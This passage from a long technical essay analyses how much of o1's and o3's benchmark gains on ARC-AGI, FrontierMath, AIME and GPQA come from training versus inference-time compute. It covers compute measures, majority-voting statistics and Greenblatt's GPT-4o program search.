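o3 may also have tried many possibilities within each sample. A chain of 56,000 tokens is long enough for the model to propose a rule, test it on the example grids, reject it and start again many times. Whether that counts as brute force depends on how good the proposed rules are, which we can't tell from the scores alone.

Chollet guessed that o3 ran a search with a second model as judge. He compared it to the tree search in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, and called each chain of thought a program written in ordinary language. By his account, a task could use tens of millions of tokens because the search had to explore a huge number of paths and back out of the bad ones.

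The token counts weaken that argument. 1,024 chains of 56,000 tokens each add up to the tens of millions of tokens used, so no further search is needed to explain the total. Interconnects made the same objection and said the only evidence for a tree search was hearsay.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI also described something simpler. He wrote in a thread on the announcement that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up the reinforcement learning further. He was summarizing the launch in general, not answering Chollet point by point. His description is evidence against a new kind of architecture, but it covers only how OpenAI made the model. A separate scoring model could still have chosen among the 1,024 answers, as one did in OpenAI's best AIME result for o1.

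If the simpler description is right, training accounts for more of the 75.7% score, because reinforcement learning taught o3 to search within a single chain of thought. That chain still used 56,000 tokens, so the inference-time computation was just as necessary.

### FrontierMath's missing settings

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In the December livestream, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said every other available model scored below 2%, while o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test time settings". He did not specify the number of samples, the token limit or the tools.

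OpenAI's FrontierMath chart had two bars for o3. A forum post titled *o3* put the dark bar at about 7% and the light bar at 25%, and presumed that the dark bar showed a single attempt. OpenAI didn't say what the light bar showed. The post guessed that it was a vote among about 128 answers, and was later updated to say that it was not pass@n.

*o3 oh my* reports that Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu described the 25.2% as pass@1. This may not mean that o3 generated only one answer per problem, because some people would also use the term for a system that generates 128 answers, takes a vote and submits the winner. By Besiroglu's figures, earlier models solved about 2% of the problems on the first attempt and about 6% when any of eight attempts could count, so the distinction can matter here.

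If the dark bar was one sample and the light bar was the same model with many, then FrontierMath gives a very different split from ARC-AGI:

| Step | Score after the step | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 2% | – | – |
| o3, dark bar | about 7% | 5 | 1.3 |
| o3, light bar | 25.2% | 18 | 1.5 |

If the guess about the two unlabelled bars is right, the step between them would account for 78% of the gain in points and 53% of the gain in log-odds. On ARC-AGI, the step from 6 samples to 1,024 made up less than a fifth on either scale. Part of the difference is that ARC Prize's smaller run already had six samples, and with them most of the easy gains from voting. Another part may be that o3 had far more room to improve on FrontierMath.

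In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released o3 on FrontierMath and got around 10%. Epoch suggested, as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), more test-time compute, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* pointed out that the model had also changed, since the December score came from a prerelease version.

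Epoch offered these explanations as possibilities and did not estimate how much each contributed, so any claim that compute caused a specific share of the 15-point drop goes beyond what Epoch reported. But a few of the explanations can be narrowed down.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between 25% on 180 problems and 10% on 290. The standard errors of the two scores are about 3.2 and 1.8 points, so the gap is about four times the standard error of the difference.

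The change of problems can't explain the whole drop either, provided that Epoch's 290 included the earlier 180. Ten per cent of 290 is 29 problems. Even if all 29 had been among the 180, the released o3 would have scored only 16% on the older set. Compute, scaffold and model version would then account for at least 9 of the 15 points.

A similar gap for o3-mini suggests that the model version may not have mattered much. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported over 32% for o3-mini at high effort with a Python tool, while Epoch got 11% with its own scaffold. Epoch again listed scaffold, compute and problem set as possible reasons and said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. Unless OpenAI also tested an unreleased version of o3-mini, the model was the same in both tests despite the 21-point gap.

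BusinessGhana's report says that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure, the dark bar, that matched Epoch's. The two figures, 7% and 10%, are close enough for chance to explain the difference, so the preview at its lower setting and the released model Epoch tested may have been about equally good. If so, most of the drop from 25% to 10% probably came from differences in how the two organisations ran the model, in some mixture of compute and scaffold that nobody outside OpenAI can separate.

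OpenAI also had unusual access to FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50. This access made the December result less independent than the one on ARC Prize's semi-private test. It is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the questions, and the low scores outside OpenAI's own setup suggest that o3 had not simply memorised the answers.

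In June 2026, Epoch released a revision of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, which included correcting 123 and removing 5 from the main set of 300. Some correct answers may have been marked wrong in 2024 and 2025 because of errors in the answer key, so the early scores could understate o3's ability. Epoch now publishes its test settings, which let a model run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem, including the tokens it reads. OpenAI has not given a token limit for o3's 25% score.

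## Choosing a measure of compute on which to match models

Researchers commonly measure compute in five ways, and the choice of measure can decide whether o1 or o3 looks better than GPT-4o at equal compute.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Repeated attempts | The length of each attempt | Reasoning models |
| Output tokens | Length, including hidden reasoning | Model size, context length, text the model reads | Large models and long chains |
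| Arithmetic operations | Length and model size | Time spent reading memory | Small models with long chains |
| Money | What a customer pays | Why the price is what it is | Whatever the vendor sells cheaply |
| Waiting time | What a user experiences | Work done in parallel | Many short samples |

Counting samples is the crudest of these measures, because one o1 answer on GPQA Diamond used almost ten times as many tokens as one GPT-4o answer.

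Token counts account for differences in length, and vendors usually report them even when they hide the reasoning. The choice of which tokens to count can still change the result. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared voting with a method in which a model writes eight solutions, rereads them and picks the best. The picking method used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, while voting used at most 0.37. In one test, the picking method trailed voting by 7.7 points at equal output tokens, and by 9.1 points when Mirzaei also counted input tokens. Counting input tokens in full probably overcorrects, because a model can process them in parallel. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates that an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token.

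### From tokens to operations

To produce a token, a model multiplies a number by each of its active parameters and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. "Active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The model also compares the new token with all the text before it, a step called attention, and that cost grows with the length of the text. Erdil's formulas give:

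operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters + 4 × layers × heads × head dimension × context length

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 32 attention heads of dimension 128. Each token therefore takes 16 billion operations plus about 524,000 for every token already in the context. The two amounts are equal when the context is around 30,500 tokens long.

Suppose this model writes either one chain of 50,000 tokens or fifty separate samples of 1,000 tokens each, with a prompt short enough to ignore. The model caches its intermediate results for earlier tokens, using about 131 kilobytes per token, and reads the whole cache to write the next token.

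| | One 50,000-token chain | Fifty 1,000-token samples |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Operations | 1.46 × 10^15 | 0.81 × 10^15 |
| Largest cache | 6.6 GB | 0.13 GB each, or 6.6 GB if all run at once |
| Total cache reads | 164 TB | 3.3 TB |
| Delay at 400 tokens per second | 125 seconds | 2.5 seconds if all run at once |

The two options use the same number of tokens, but the single chain takes 1.8 times the operations and 50 times the cache reads, because its average context is 25,000 tokens instead of 500. The speed of 400 tokens per second is about the fastest that Erdil lists for the similar Llama 3 8B. A real chain would slow down as its cache grew, so 125 seconds is an underestimate.

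*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines operations and memory reads into one measure. It multiplies the bytes read by the number of operations the chip could have done in the time it takes to read one byte, then adds the result to the operation count. It leaves out reads of the model's weights, since a busy server shares each of those reads among many requests. An H100 can do about 300 operations per byte read by Erdil's figures, so the single chain uses about 28 times as much compute as the fifty samples on this measure.

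When Sadhukhan and colleagues tested the Qwen3 family on AIME 2024, which models looked efficient depended on how they measured compute. When they counted only operations, every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters was the best choice over some range of budgets. When they also counted memory, the 14-billion model beat the 4- and 8-billion ones even at accuracies below 40%. Small models have large caches for their size. The 0.6-billion model needs 3.5 GB to hold 32,000 tokens, nearly three times the size of its weights, while the 32-billion model needs only 8 GB.

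Energy is another option, and it can also put small models at a disadvantage. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2025) found that chain-of-thought prompting made a 1-billion-parameter Llama use 120 to 150 times as much energy, while switching to an 8-billion-parameter model instead increased energy use by 35 to 65% and raised accuracy more.

Since the sizes and architectures of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are secret, outsiders have to estimate compute from token counts. If GPT-4o and o1 are about the same size, token counts should be a good approximation for o1's GPQA answers of a few thousand tokens. For the o3 preview's 56,000-token samples, they could understate compute considerably, unless OpenAI uses a more efficient form of attention.

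### Prices and waiting times

Prices are an unreliable substitute for the model details that OpenAI keeps secret. A larger model should cost more per token, but OpenAI sets the price and can change it without changing the model. When it cut o3's price on 10 June 2025, Simon Willison (2025), a developer who tracks model prices, recorded a drop from $40 to $8 per million output tokens, with GPT-4o at $10. A comparison matched on dollars would have given GPT-4o four times as many output tokens as o3 the day before the cut, and 20% fewer the day after.

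*O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025) called the cheaper o3 the "same exact model" and attributed the price cut to better software for running it. Willison also quoted Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, as saying that the weights were the same. OpenAI's own costs may have fallen, but o3's scores still depended just as much on long reasoning. ARC Prize's repeated repricing of the o3 preview shows the same problem with using price to measure compute.

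Prices also tend to understate the cost of long chains of thought. Most vendors charge the same for the hundredth token as for the hundred-thousandth, although the later one costs more to produce. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that cache reads alone cost about $6 per million output tokens at a context of 100,000 tokens. With a flat price, users who get short answers subsidize those who get long ones.

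Waiting time has the opposite bias, because fifty samples can run at once while a single chain has to be written in order. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) took a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and made it skip its thinking phase by filling that section with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished. On olympiad maths problems, choosing among several of these answers generated in parallel beat normal thinking with a ninth of the delay.

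Matching models on waiting time also favours large models more than matching them on operation counts does. By Erdil's rule of thumb, a dense model's speed falls with the square root of its size, so a model 100 times as large takes only about ten times as long per token. Mirzaei counted tokens instead of time because time depends on the hardware, how many requests it handles together, and how much of the work runs in parallel.

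### Caps, averages and curves

The simplest way to match two models is to give them the same token limit. An early paper, *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024), argued for taking budgets into account when comparing reasoning methods and, according to Mirzaei, capped every method at 20 queries or 10,000 tokens. But models use very different amounts of what a cap allows.

A low token cap understates a reasoning model's ability because it cuts the model off before it finishes. Ma and colleagues gave their model about 700 tokens per problem on AMC 2023, an American high-school maths contest, and forced it to answer when it ran out. It scored 28.9% with thinking and 51.3% without. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking generally gave better single-sample scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also found that lower output limits reduced the accuracy of small reasoning models,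 and recommended large limits.

Raising a token cap and rerunning the test is one way to check whether the cap is too low. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) raised the cap from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens for sixteen reasoning configurations that had used up the original allowance. Some improved, but at least one got worse.

A generous cap, by contrast, understates what a chat model can do, because the model stops early and leaves most of its allowance unused. In Mirzaei's tests, the chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 70.1% on GSM8K with an average of 297 tokens. Raising its limit to 5,000 tokens would change little, since it had already finished. But a vote among 16 of its samples used 4,749 tokens and scored 80.9%, almost 11 points more than its single answer.

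Mirzaei avoided both problems by matching on average token use. He drew 16 samples per question, calculated the score and token use of voting among different numbers of them, and drew a curve through the results. He then compared each alternative method with the point on the curve that had the same average token use. The choice of baseline can make a large difference. When the same 1.5-billion-parameter model criticised and rewrote its answers, it scored 72.0%, apparently a small gain over a single sample, but voting scored 78.3% with the same number of tokens (1,784).

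Even when average compute is matched, a reasoning model can write more on hard questions and less on easy ones, whereas a fixed number of samples per question spreads compute more evenly. That flexibility is arguably part of what the reasoning model's training achieved, so it makes sense to leave it in the comparison, but the report should include this caveat.

Effort settings cannot replace measurements of the compute a model uses. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that some vendors offer a token limit while others offer named levels or an on-off switch, and that the computation behind these settings is not fully comparable. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* found eight cases in which a provider ignored a request to turn reasoning off.

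Ma and colleagues would have reached one conclusion about thinking if they had tested only at 700 tokens, and the opposite conclusion if they had tested only at 3,500. The result also depends on how hard the questions are. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* compared standard and reasoning models on puzzles at equal inference compute and found that the standard models did better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on the hardest. Publishing the whole curve of score against compute for each benchmark is much safer than choosing one point.

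The cost of choosing among samples also belongs in the budget. Voting costs almost nothing, but a model that checks solutions can cost more than the one that writes them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write out checks of its own solutions to MATH problems. With S solutions and V checks of each, the cost in units of one solution is:

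cost = S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. They used λ = 2 and up to 32 checks, so one fully checked solution could cost as much as 65 unchecked ones. At equal numbers of solutions, checking looked four times as efficient as voting. Once they counted the checks, it needed eight times the compute to match voting, and 128 times to beat voting's best score by 3.8%. OpenAI did not disclose what it cost to score the 1,000 samples behind o1's 93% on AIME, so even the sample count is an incomplete measure of that result.

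### Open models matched by operations

Open models let researchers count operations properly. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (December 2025), Prucs, Csutora and colleagues tested 19 open models on GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and a Harvard-MIT maths tournament. Each model answered each question once and could use its full context window. The researchers calculated the operations from each model's architecture, including attention, and plotted accuracy against the average number of operations per question. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and number of operations.

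Accuracy first rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, then flattened. On GSM8K and MATH-500 it flattened below 10^16 operations per question. That is a loose upper bound, since 10^16 operations are enough to generate nearly seven of the 50,000-token chains in the example above. On AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond accuracy flattened at much higher budgets, which the paper does not specify.

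Because these curves run through different models, they mix better training with more compute. The three effort settings of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b keep the weights fixed and show a similar pattern:

| Benchmark | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| MATH-500 | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

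Medium effort left no room for improvement on the two easier maths sets. On AIME 2025, high effort added another 23 points, but that is only seven problems, since the test has 30 and each was attempted once.

Prucs and colleagues also concluded that, by reasoning for longer, models of 1 to 8 billion parameters could match some with over 30 billion while using less total compute. Sadhukhan and colleagues dispute this kind of conclusion because counting operations leaves out the work of reading those long chains from memory. The strong results of mixture-of-experts models have a similar weakness. The operation count for Qwen3-30B-A3B reflects only the roughly 3 billion parameters it uses per token, but a server must hold all 30 billion in memory.

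Almost all the models, like o3 on ARC-AGI, spent more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. The average compute a model uses therefore depends on the questions, and models matched on compute on one benchmark may not be matched on another.

Benchmark scores are sensitive to the test setup. Prucs and colleagues measured 50.0% on AIME 2025 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whose published score is 76.3%. Differences in sampling settings or voting may explain this gap, which is larger than many of the gaps between models.

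### A checklist for matched comparisons

Before calling a comparison matched, a report should state:

- the exact model versions, prompts and tools
- the measure of compute, and whether it includes hidden reasoning, input, discarded samples and the cost of choosing an answer
- the average amount each model actually used, as well as any cap
- how many answers hit the cap, and how the report scored them
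- the number of samples per answer and the rule for combining them
- scores at several budgets, with the number of questions and the uncertainty
- the active parameters and attention design if it matches on operations, the prices and their date if it matches on money, or the hardware and degree of parallelism if it matches on time

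## How far GPT-4o gets when it is given more samples

If o1 is just GPT-4o with more time to work, GPT-4o should come close to o1's scores when given as much computation. GPT-4o usually stops after a few hundred tokens, so the practical way to give it more computation per question is to run it many times. OpenAI's launch table includes a test of this kind, and in 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran a much larger one on ARC-AGI. The two tests gave very different results, mainly because Greenblatt had a way to check the answers.

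### 64 votes against one o1 answer

The figures below come from OpenAI's table. The last column divides GPT-4o's gain from voting by the gap between the two models' single-sample scores.

| Test | GPT-4o, one sample | GPT-4o, 64 votes | o1, one sample | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.4 | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 56.1 | 77.3 | 21% |
| – Biology | 61.6 | 63.2 | 69.2 | 21% |
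| – Chemistry | 40.2 | 43.0 | 64.7 | 11% |
| – Physics | 59.5 | 68.6 | 92.8 | 27% |

Voting closed about 6% of the gap on AIME and about 20% on GPQA. The biology figure means little, because 1.6 points on 19 questions is about a third of a question.

This is a fair test of the "more compute" account only if the 64 GPT-4o answers used at least as much compute as one o1 answer. On GPQA they almost certainly did. At the average lengths that Balachandran and colleagues measured, 64 GPT-4o answers come to about 23,700 tokens, nearly seven times o1's 3,500. A vote among nine or ten answers would have used about as many tokens as o1. Even if o1 used 8,800 tokens per question at launch, the rough estimate for o1-preview, GPT-4o still used 2.7 times as many. o1 could have used more compute per token, but it would have needed nearly seven times as much to cancel the difference in the measured counts.

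The AIME budget is harder to estimate. *The Price of a Second Thought* (2025) reports that a chat model solved one AIME 2024 problem in 822 tokens. If GPT-4o's answers were about that long, 64 of them would use 53,000 tokens. In Balachandran and colleagues' chart for the 2025 AIME, every model, including o1, averages fewer than 20,000 tokens. GPT-4o would again have the larger budget, but this estimate relies on one problem and a different chat model. If o1 also used two or three times as many tokens at its launch setting as in the later tests, the two budgets would be about equal.

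Anthropic's models provide a rough check. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning on extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. The combined increase is 20 to 60 times, and the upper end is a little below the 64 samples GPT-4o had.

ARC Prize's published running times are too inconsistent to compare 64 GPT-4o answers with one from o1-preview. Its post lists 4.2 minutes per puzzle for o1-preview and 0.3 for GPT-4o, so 64 GPT-4o answers, run one after another, would take more than four times as long as one from o1-preview. But the same post gives 70 hours for o1-preview's full run on the 400 public tasks and 30 minutes for GPT-4o's, a ratio of 140, which would mean the 64 answers take less than half as long as o1-preview's one.

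Voting is also a reasonable method when nobody can check the answers. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared it with picking the highest-scored sample, having a model revise its answers in sequence, and combining the outputs of several model calls. Voting did best on MATH, AIME and GPQA, for both reasoning and chat models, though some of the methods that use more compute were run only once. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) found that voting clearly beat choosing the answer the model had assigned the highest probability.

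### Why voting stalls

Taking more votes gives a better estimate of which answer the model produces most often. It does nothing to make that answer correct.

Suppose each sample gives the right answer with probability p and the most common wrong answer with probability q. After n samples, the right answer leads by this many votes on average:

expected lead = n(p − q)

The random variation around that lead has a standard deviation of:

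√(n(p + q − (p − q)²))

The lead grows in proportion to n, while its variation grows only with the square root of n. With enough samples, the chance of success therefore approaches 100% if p is larger than q, and zero if q is larger.

This table works through two cases. It assumes that all other samples give answers that never repeat, and that ties are random.

| Samples | Vote is right: p = 0.3, q = 0.1 | Vote is right: p = 0.2, q = 0.35 | At least one sample is right: p = 0.2 |
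|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 44% | 23% | 59% |
| 16 | 90% | 21% | 97% |
| 64 | over 99% | 5% | over 99% |
| 256 | over 99% | under 0.1% | over 99% |

When the probability of the correct answer (p) is 0.3 and that of the most common wrong answer (q) is 0.1, a single sample is wrong 70% of the time, but voting almost always picks the correct answer because the errors are scattered. When p is 0.2 and q is 0.35, voting helps very slightly at first because a few votes are enough to beat the scattered answers. As more samples are added, the most common wrong answer wins the vote more often. With 64 samples, voting is much less accurate than a single try, even though about 13 of the samples are correct.

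A model's benchmark score under majority voting levels off at roughly the share of questions where its most common answer is right. With 64 tries per problem, GPT-4o scored 13.4% on AIME, or about four problems out of 30. Its most common answer to the other 26 or so was wrong, and more votes would have left most of those answers wrong.

GPQA poses a further difficulty because each question has only four options, so the wrong answers can be spread over only three. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites Ding's (2026) finding that GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI chat model, was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Althoubi cautions against reading that number too precisely, since students in a graduate course submitted the runs and did not record the exact model versions.

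### Voting gains from different starting scores

The number of points voting adds to a chat model and a reasoning model can be a misleading measure of which one makes better use of extra samples, as Althoubi's study from September 2026 shows.

Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without a reasoning phase using the same weights. Adding four other open models gave four reasoning and four non-reasoning configurations. Each configuration answered every problem eight times. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a vote among eight samples scored 3.5 points higher than a single sample for the non-reasoning models and 1.1 points higher for the reasoning models.

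But the reasoning models were already at about 95%, with 4 to 5 points left to gain, while the others had 10 to 16. Althoubi divided each gain by what was available:

share of errors removed = (score with 8 votes − score with 1 sample) / (100% − score with 1 sample)

The two groups removed almost the same share of errors, 0.250 for the reasoning models and 0.249 for the others. The threefold difference came entirely from their starting scores. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models removed a larger share of errors, 0.163 compared with 0.091 for the others.

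The same calculation changes the picture for OpenAI's models:

| Test | Model | One sample | Points added by 64 votes | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | 9.3 | 4.1 | 5% |
| AIME 2024 | o1-preview | 44.6 | 12.1 | 22% |
| AIME 2024 | o1 | 74.4 | 8.9 | 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 50.6 | 5.5 | 11% |
| GPQA Diamond | o1-preview | 73.3 | 5.0 | 19% |
| GPQA Diamond | o1 | 77.3 | 0.7 | 3% |

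Voting on AIME raised o1's score by about twice as many points as GPT-4o's, and it removed almost eight times as large a share of the errors made without voting. On GPQA, GPT-4o and o1-preview gained about the same number of points, but voting removed a larger share of o1-preview's errors. The share of errors removed is an imperfect measure because it treats every error as one that voting could fix.

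Althoubi also looked at why the effects cancelled on MATH-500. With reasoning switched on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, which makes them harder to outvote. For the larger Qwen3 model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also made the models right more often. On average across the five benchmarks, the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right, so that a wrong answer could win the vote, fell from 37% to 14%.

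GPT-4o struggles on AIME because nearly every problem falls into that group. In Althoubi's tests, voting found the right answer to only 14% of such problems for the non-reasoning models and 10% for the reasoning models, a difference that could be due to chance. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence did not help either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none did significantly better than a plain vote.

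### Having a right answer without finding it

These methods can fail to pick a right answer that is among the samples, as the last column of the voting example shows. At p = 0.2, a set of 16 samples contains a right answer 97% of the time, but the vote picks it only 21% of the time.

Researchers knew about this gap before o1. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* compared voting with pass@k in 2022, and in 2024 Brown and colleagues tested a small Llama model and showed how wide the gap could become. Repeated sampling therefore helps mainly where answers are easy to check.

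Balachandran and colleagues measured how much GPT-4o would gain from a perfect checker. On GPQA, GPT-4o averaged 48.1%, and at least one of five samples was right on 74.2% of questions. o1 averaged 76.7%, so five samples and a perfect checker would close 91% of the gap between the two models.

That result is almost no evidence that o1 is GPT-4o with more compute, because most of the score on a multiple-choice test comes from the perfect checker. On a four-option test, five random guesses would include the right answer 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of the time. GPT-4o's 74.2% is slightly lower because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

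Tasks without a short list of options are more informative. On 3SAT, a logic puzzle where the model must find values that satisfy every clause, GPT-4o rose from 13.0% to 35.1% with five samples and a perfect checker, still far below o1's average of 88.9%. On easy versions of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of points, more calls raised GPT-4o from 42% to 95%, almost level with o1. On hard versions, even hundreds of calls made little difference. Extra samples can help when GPT-4o is occasionally right, but they can't help much when it hardly ever is.

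A model can sometimes check its own answers. Balachandran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, a chat model from Google, sampled many answers and verified them itself. It outscored o1-preview, and its accuracy kept rising after the accuracy from voting had levelled off. This is the best evidence here for the "more compute" account, and it means GPT-4o's result with 64 votes is not the limit for chat models. But the comparison with o1-preview is matched only if the compute used for sampling and checking is counted.

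### Greenblatt's programs

Every ARC-AGI task includes a few solved examples, which can be used to check guesses. In June 2024, before o1 was released, Greenblatt used these examples to test thousands of GPT-4o's guesses per task (*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, 2024).

GPT-4o did not draw the answer grid directly. Greenblatt asked it to reason about the hidden rule and then write a Python program that carried it out. The method had four stages:

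1. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs for each task.
2. Greenblatt's code ran them on the solved examples and picked the 12 most promising failures.
3. GPT-4o saw what those programs had produced and wrote about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. Programs that got every example right voted on the answer to the test grid, and the top three answers went in as guesses.

Greenblatt ran most of this on 100 of the public evaluation tasks, trying several versions of the prompt:

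| Prompt | Programs per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,024 | 25% |
| Better grid descriptions, separate prompts for tasks that change grid size | 1,024 | 27% |
| A variant of that prompt | 1,024 | 28% |
| Added list of differences between input and output | 1,024 | 30% |
| The same prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All of the above combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Combined, plus corrections | about 8,000 | 50% |

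The full method scored 72% on 100 of the easier training tasks, which Greenblatt had held back while developing it. With two guesses instead of three, the scores fell slightly, to 70% on the training tasks and 48% on the public ones.

ARC Prize later verified a run with fewer programs, 2,048 per task by its count. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the run scored 43% on the semi-private tasks and 42% on the public ones. GPT-4o scored 5% and 9% on those sets when it had one try at producing the grid directly. The semi-private result also eased a concern, raised in comments on Greenblatt's post, that GPT-4o might have seen the public tasks in training.

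#### What the checker and the prompts contributed

With the best prompt and no corrections, each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. At that rate, a score of 34% with 2,048 programs implies about 10% with eight, roughly what GPT-4o scored with one direct answer. Writing programs apparently helped mainly because the computer could test each one on the examples, so drawing more programs kept raising the score.

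If GPT-4o writes a correct program once in 1,000 tries, a set of 2,048 programs has an 87% chance of containing at least one correct program. In an ordinary vote, those one or two programs would lose to any mistake that GPT-4o made more often. If the programs are first checked against the examples, the correct ones compete only with wrong programs that also fit every example. This is why sampling took GPT-4o from 5% to 43% on ARC-AGI, while a vote among 64 answers added only 4 points on AIME. Greenblatt did not report a run without the checker, so its exact contribution is unknown.

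The better prompts added 5 points at 1,024 programs, a gain that would otherwise take many more samples. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 37% would take about 4,000 programs with the best prompt and 43,000 with the original. Much of the improvement came from helping GPT-4o read the puzzle. It could not read the colours from an image larger than 12 by 12 cells, so Greenblatt added text that listed where each colour appeared and which cells had changed.

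The corrections helped even more. They fixed about a fifth of the tasks that were still failing, which raised the score from 37% to 50%. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without them would have taken 100,000 programs per task with the best prompt and 1.5 million with the original. The corrections also depended on the checker, because GPT-4o had to see where each program went wrong.

Some readers thought Greenblatt deserved most of the credit. One commenter argued that he had studied the benchmark and designed an algorithm that gave part of the work to GPT-4o. Greenblatt agreed that the credit was shared. He had spent about six days and $40,000 on the method, with much of the time going into the prompts. It would have been much worse without careful design, but it would not have worked at all without GPT-4o or a similar model.

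Results from programs that use no language model partly support the sceptics. Chollet and colleagues report that one brute-force search scored 40% on the fully private tasks, and that such searches did about as well as methods guided by language models at comparable budgets. But those searches combine operations that people designed for these puzzles. Greenblatt pointed out that testing 6,000 random Python programs would fail, so GPT-4o must have proposed programs that were already close to the right rule.

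#### How this compares with o1 and o3

On the semi-private tasks, Greenblatt scored 43% with GPT-4o, while o1-preview scored 18%. This shows that the method used around a model can matter more than the choice between these two models. GPT-4o is not necessarily the better model at equal compute, because o1-preview had one try, a plain prompt and no checker.

The comparison with o3 is more useful because ARC Prize published o3's token counts. o3's 6-sample run used 335,000 tokens per task and scored 75.7%. Dividing that many tokens among Greenblatt's 2,048 programs would leave only 164 for each, too few for step-by-step reasoning followed by a program. So Greenblatt's method almost certainly used more tokens than o3's smaller run, and it closed a little over half of the gap between GPT-4o's 5% and o3's score.

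Closing the rest of the gap by sampling alone would have taken a huge amount of compute. Greenblatt estimated that the method would need about 2 million programs per task to reach 70% on the public tasks. This assumes that corrections would keep fixing a fifth of the failures, which he called dubious. Even at 200 tokens per program, probably an underestimate, that is 400 million tokens per task. o3 scored 82.8% on the public tasks with 278,000 tokens per task. Part of that advantage came from practice on the format, because OpenAI had included ARC training puzzles in o3's training, but a more than thousandfold difference in tokens is hard to explain without a much better model.

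Greenblatt had expected training to replace some of this sampling. In June 2024 he gave a 70% chance that three top engineers could beat typical crowd workers on ARC-AGI for less than $100 per task, if they had a year, $10 million of compute and the ability to fine-tune GPT-4o. After the o3 announcement, he wrote that o3 seemed to match those workers at about $20 per task, and that this had probably depended on other advances in reinforcement learning.

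## Equal-budget tests on open models

With open models, researchers can switch off the reasoning, choose exactly where to cut it short, or run the model from before its reasoning training. Nobody outside OpenAI can do any of this with o1, so tests on open models separate the effects of training and inference-time compute much more cleanly.

These results carry over to o1 and o3 only in part, and the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its size. Most of the open models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and their reinforcement learning often lasted a few hundred steps, while OpenAI describes its own as large-scale. Several tests also start from a base model, which often fails to give its answer in the required format, so some of the improvement comes from learning that format. GPT-4o is a finished chat model, so less of the gap between it and o1 comes from this.

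### Giving the base model hundreds of tries

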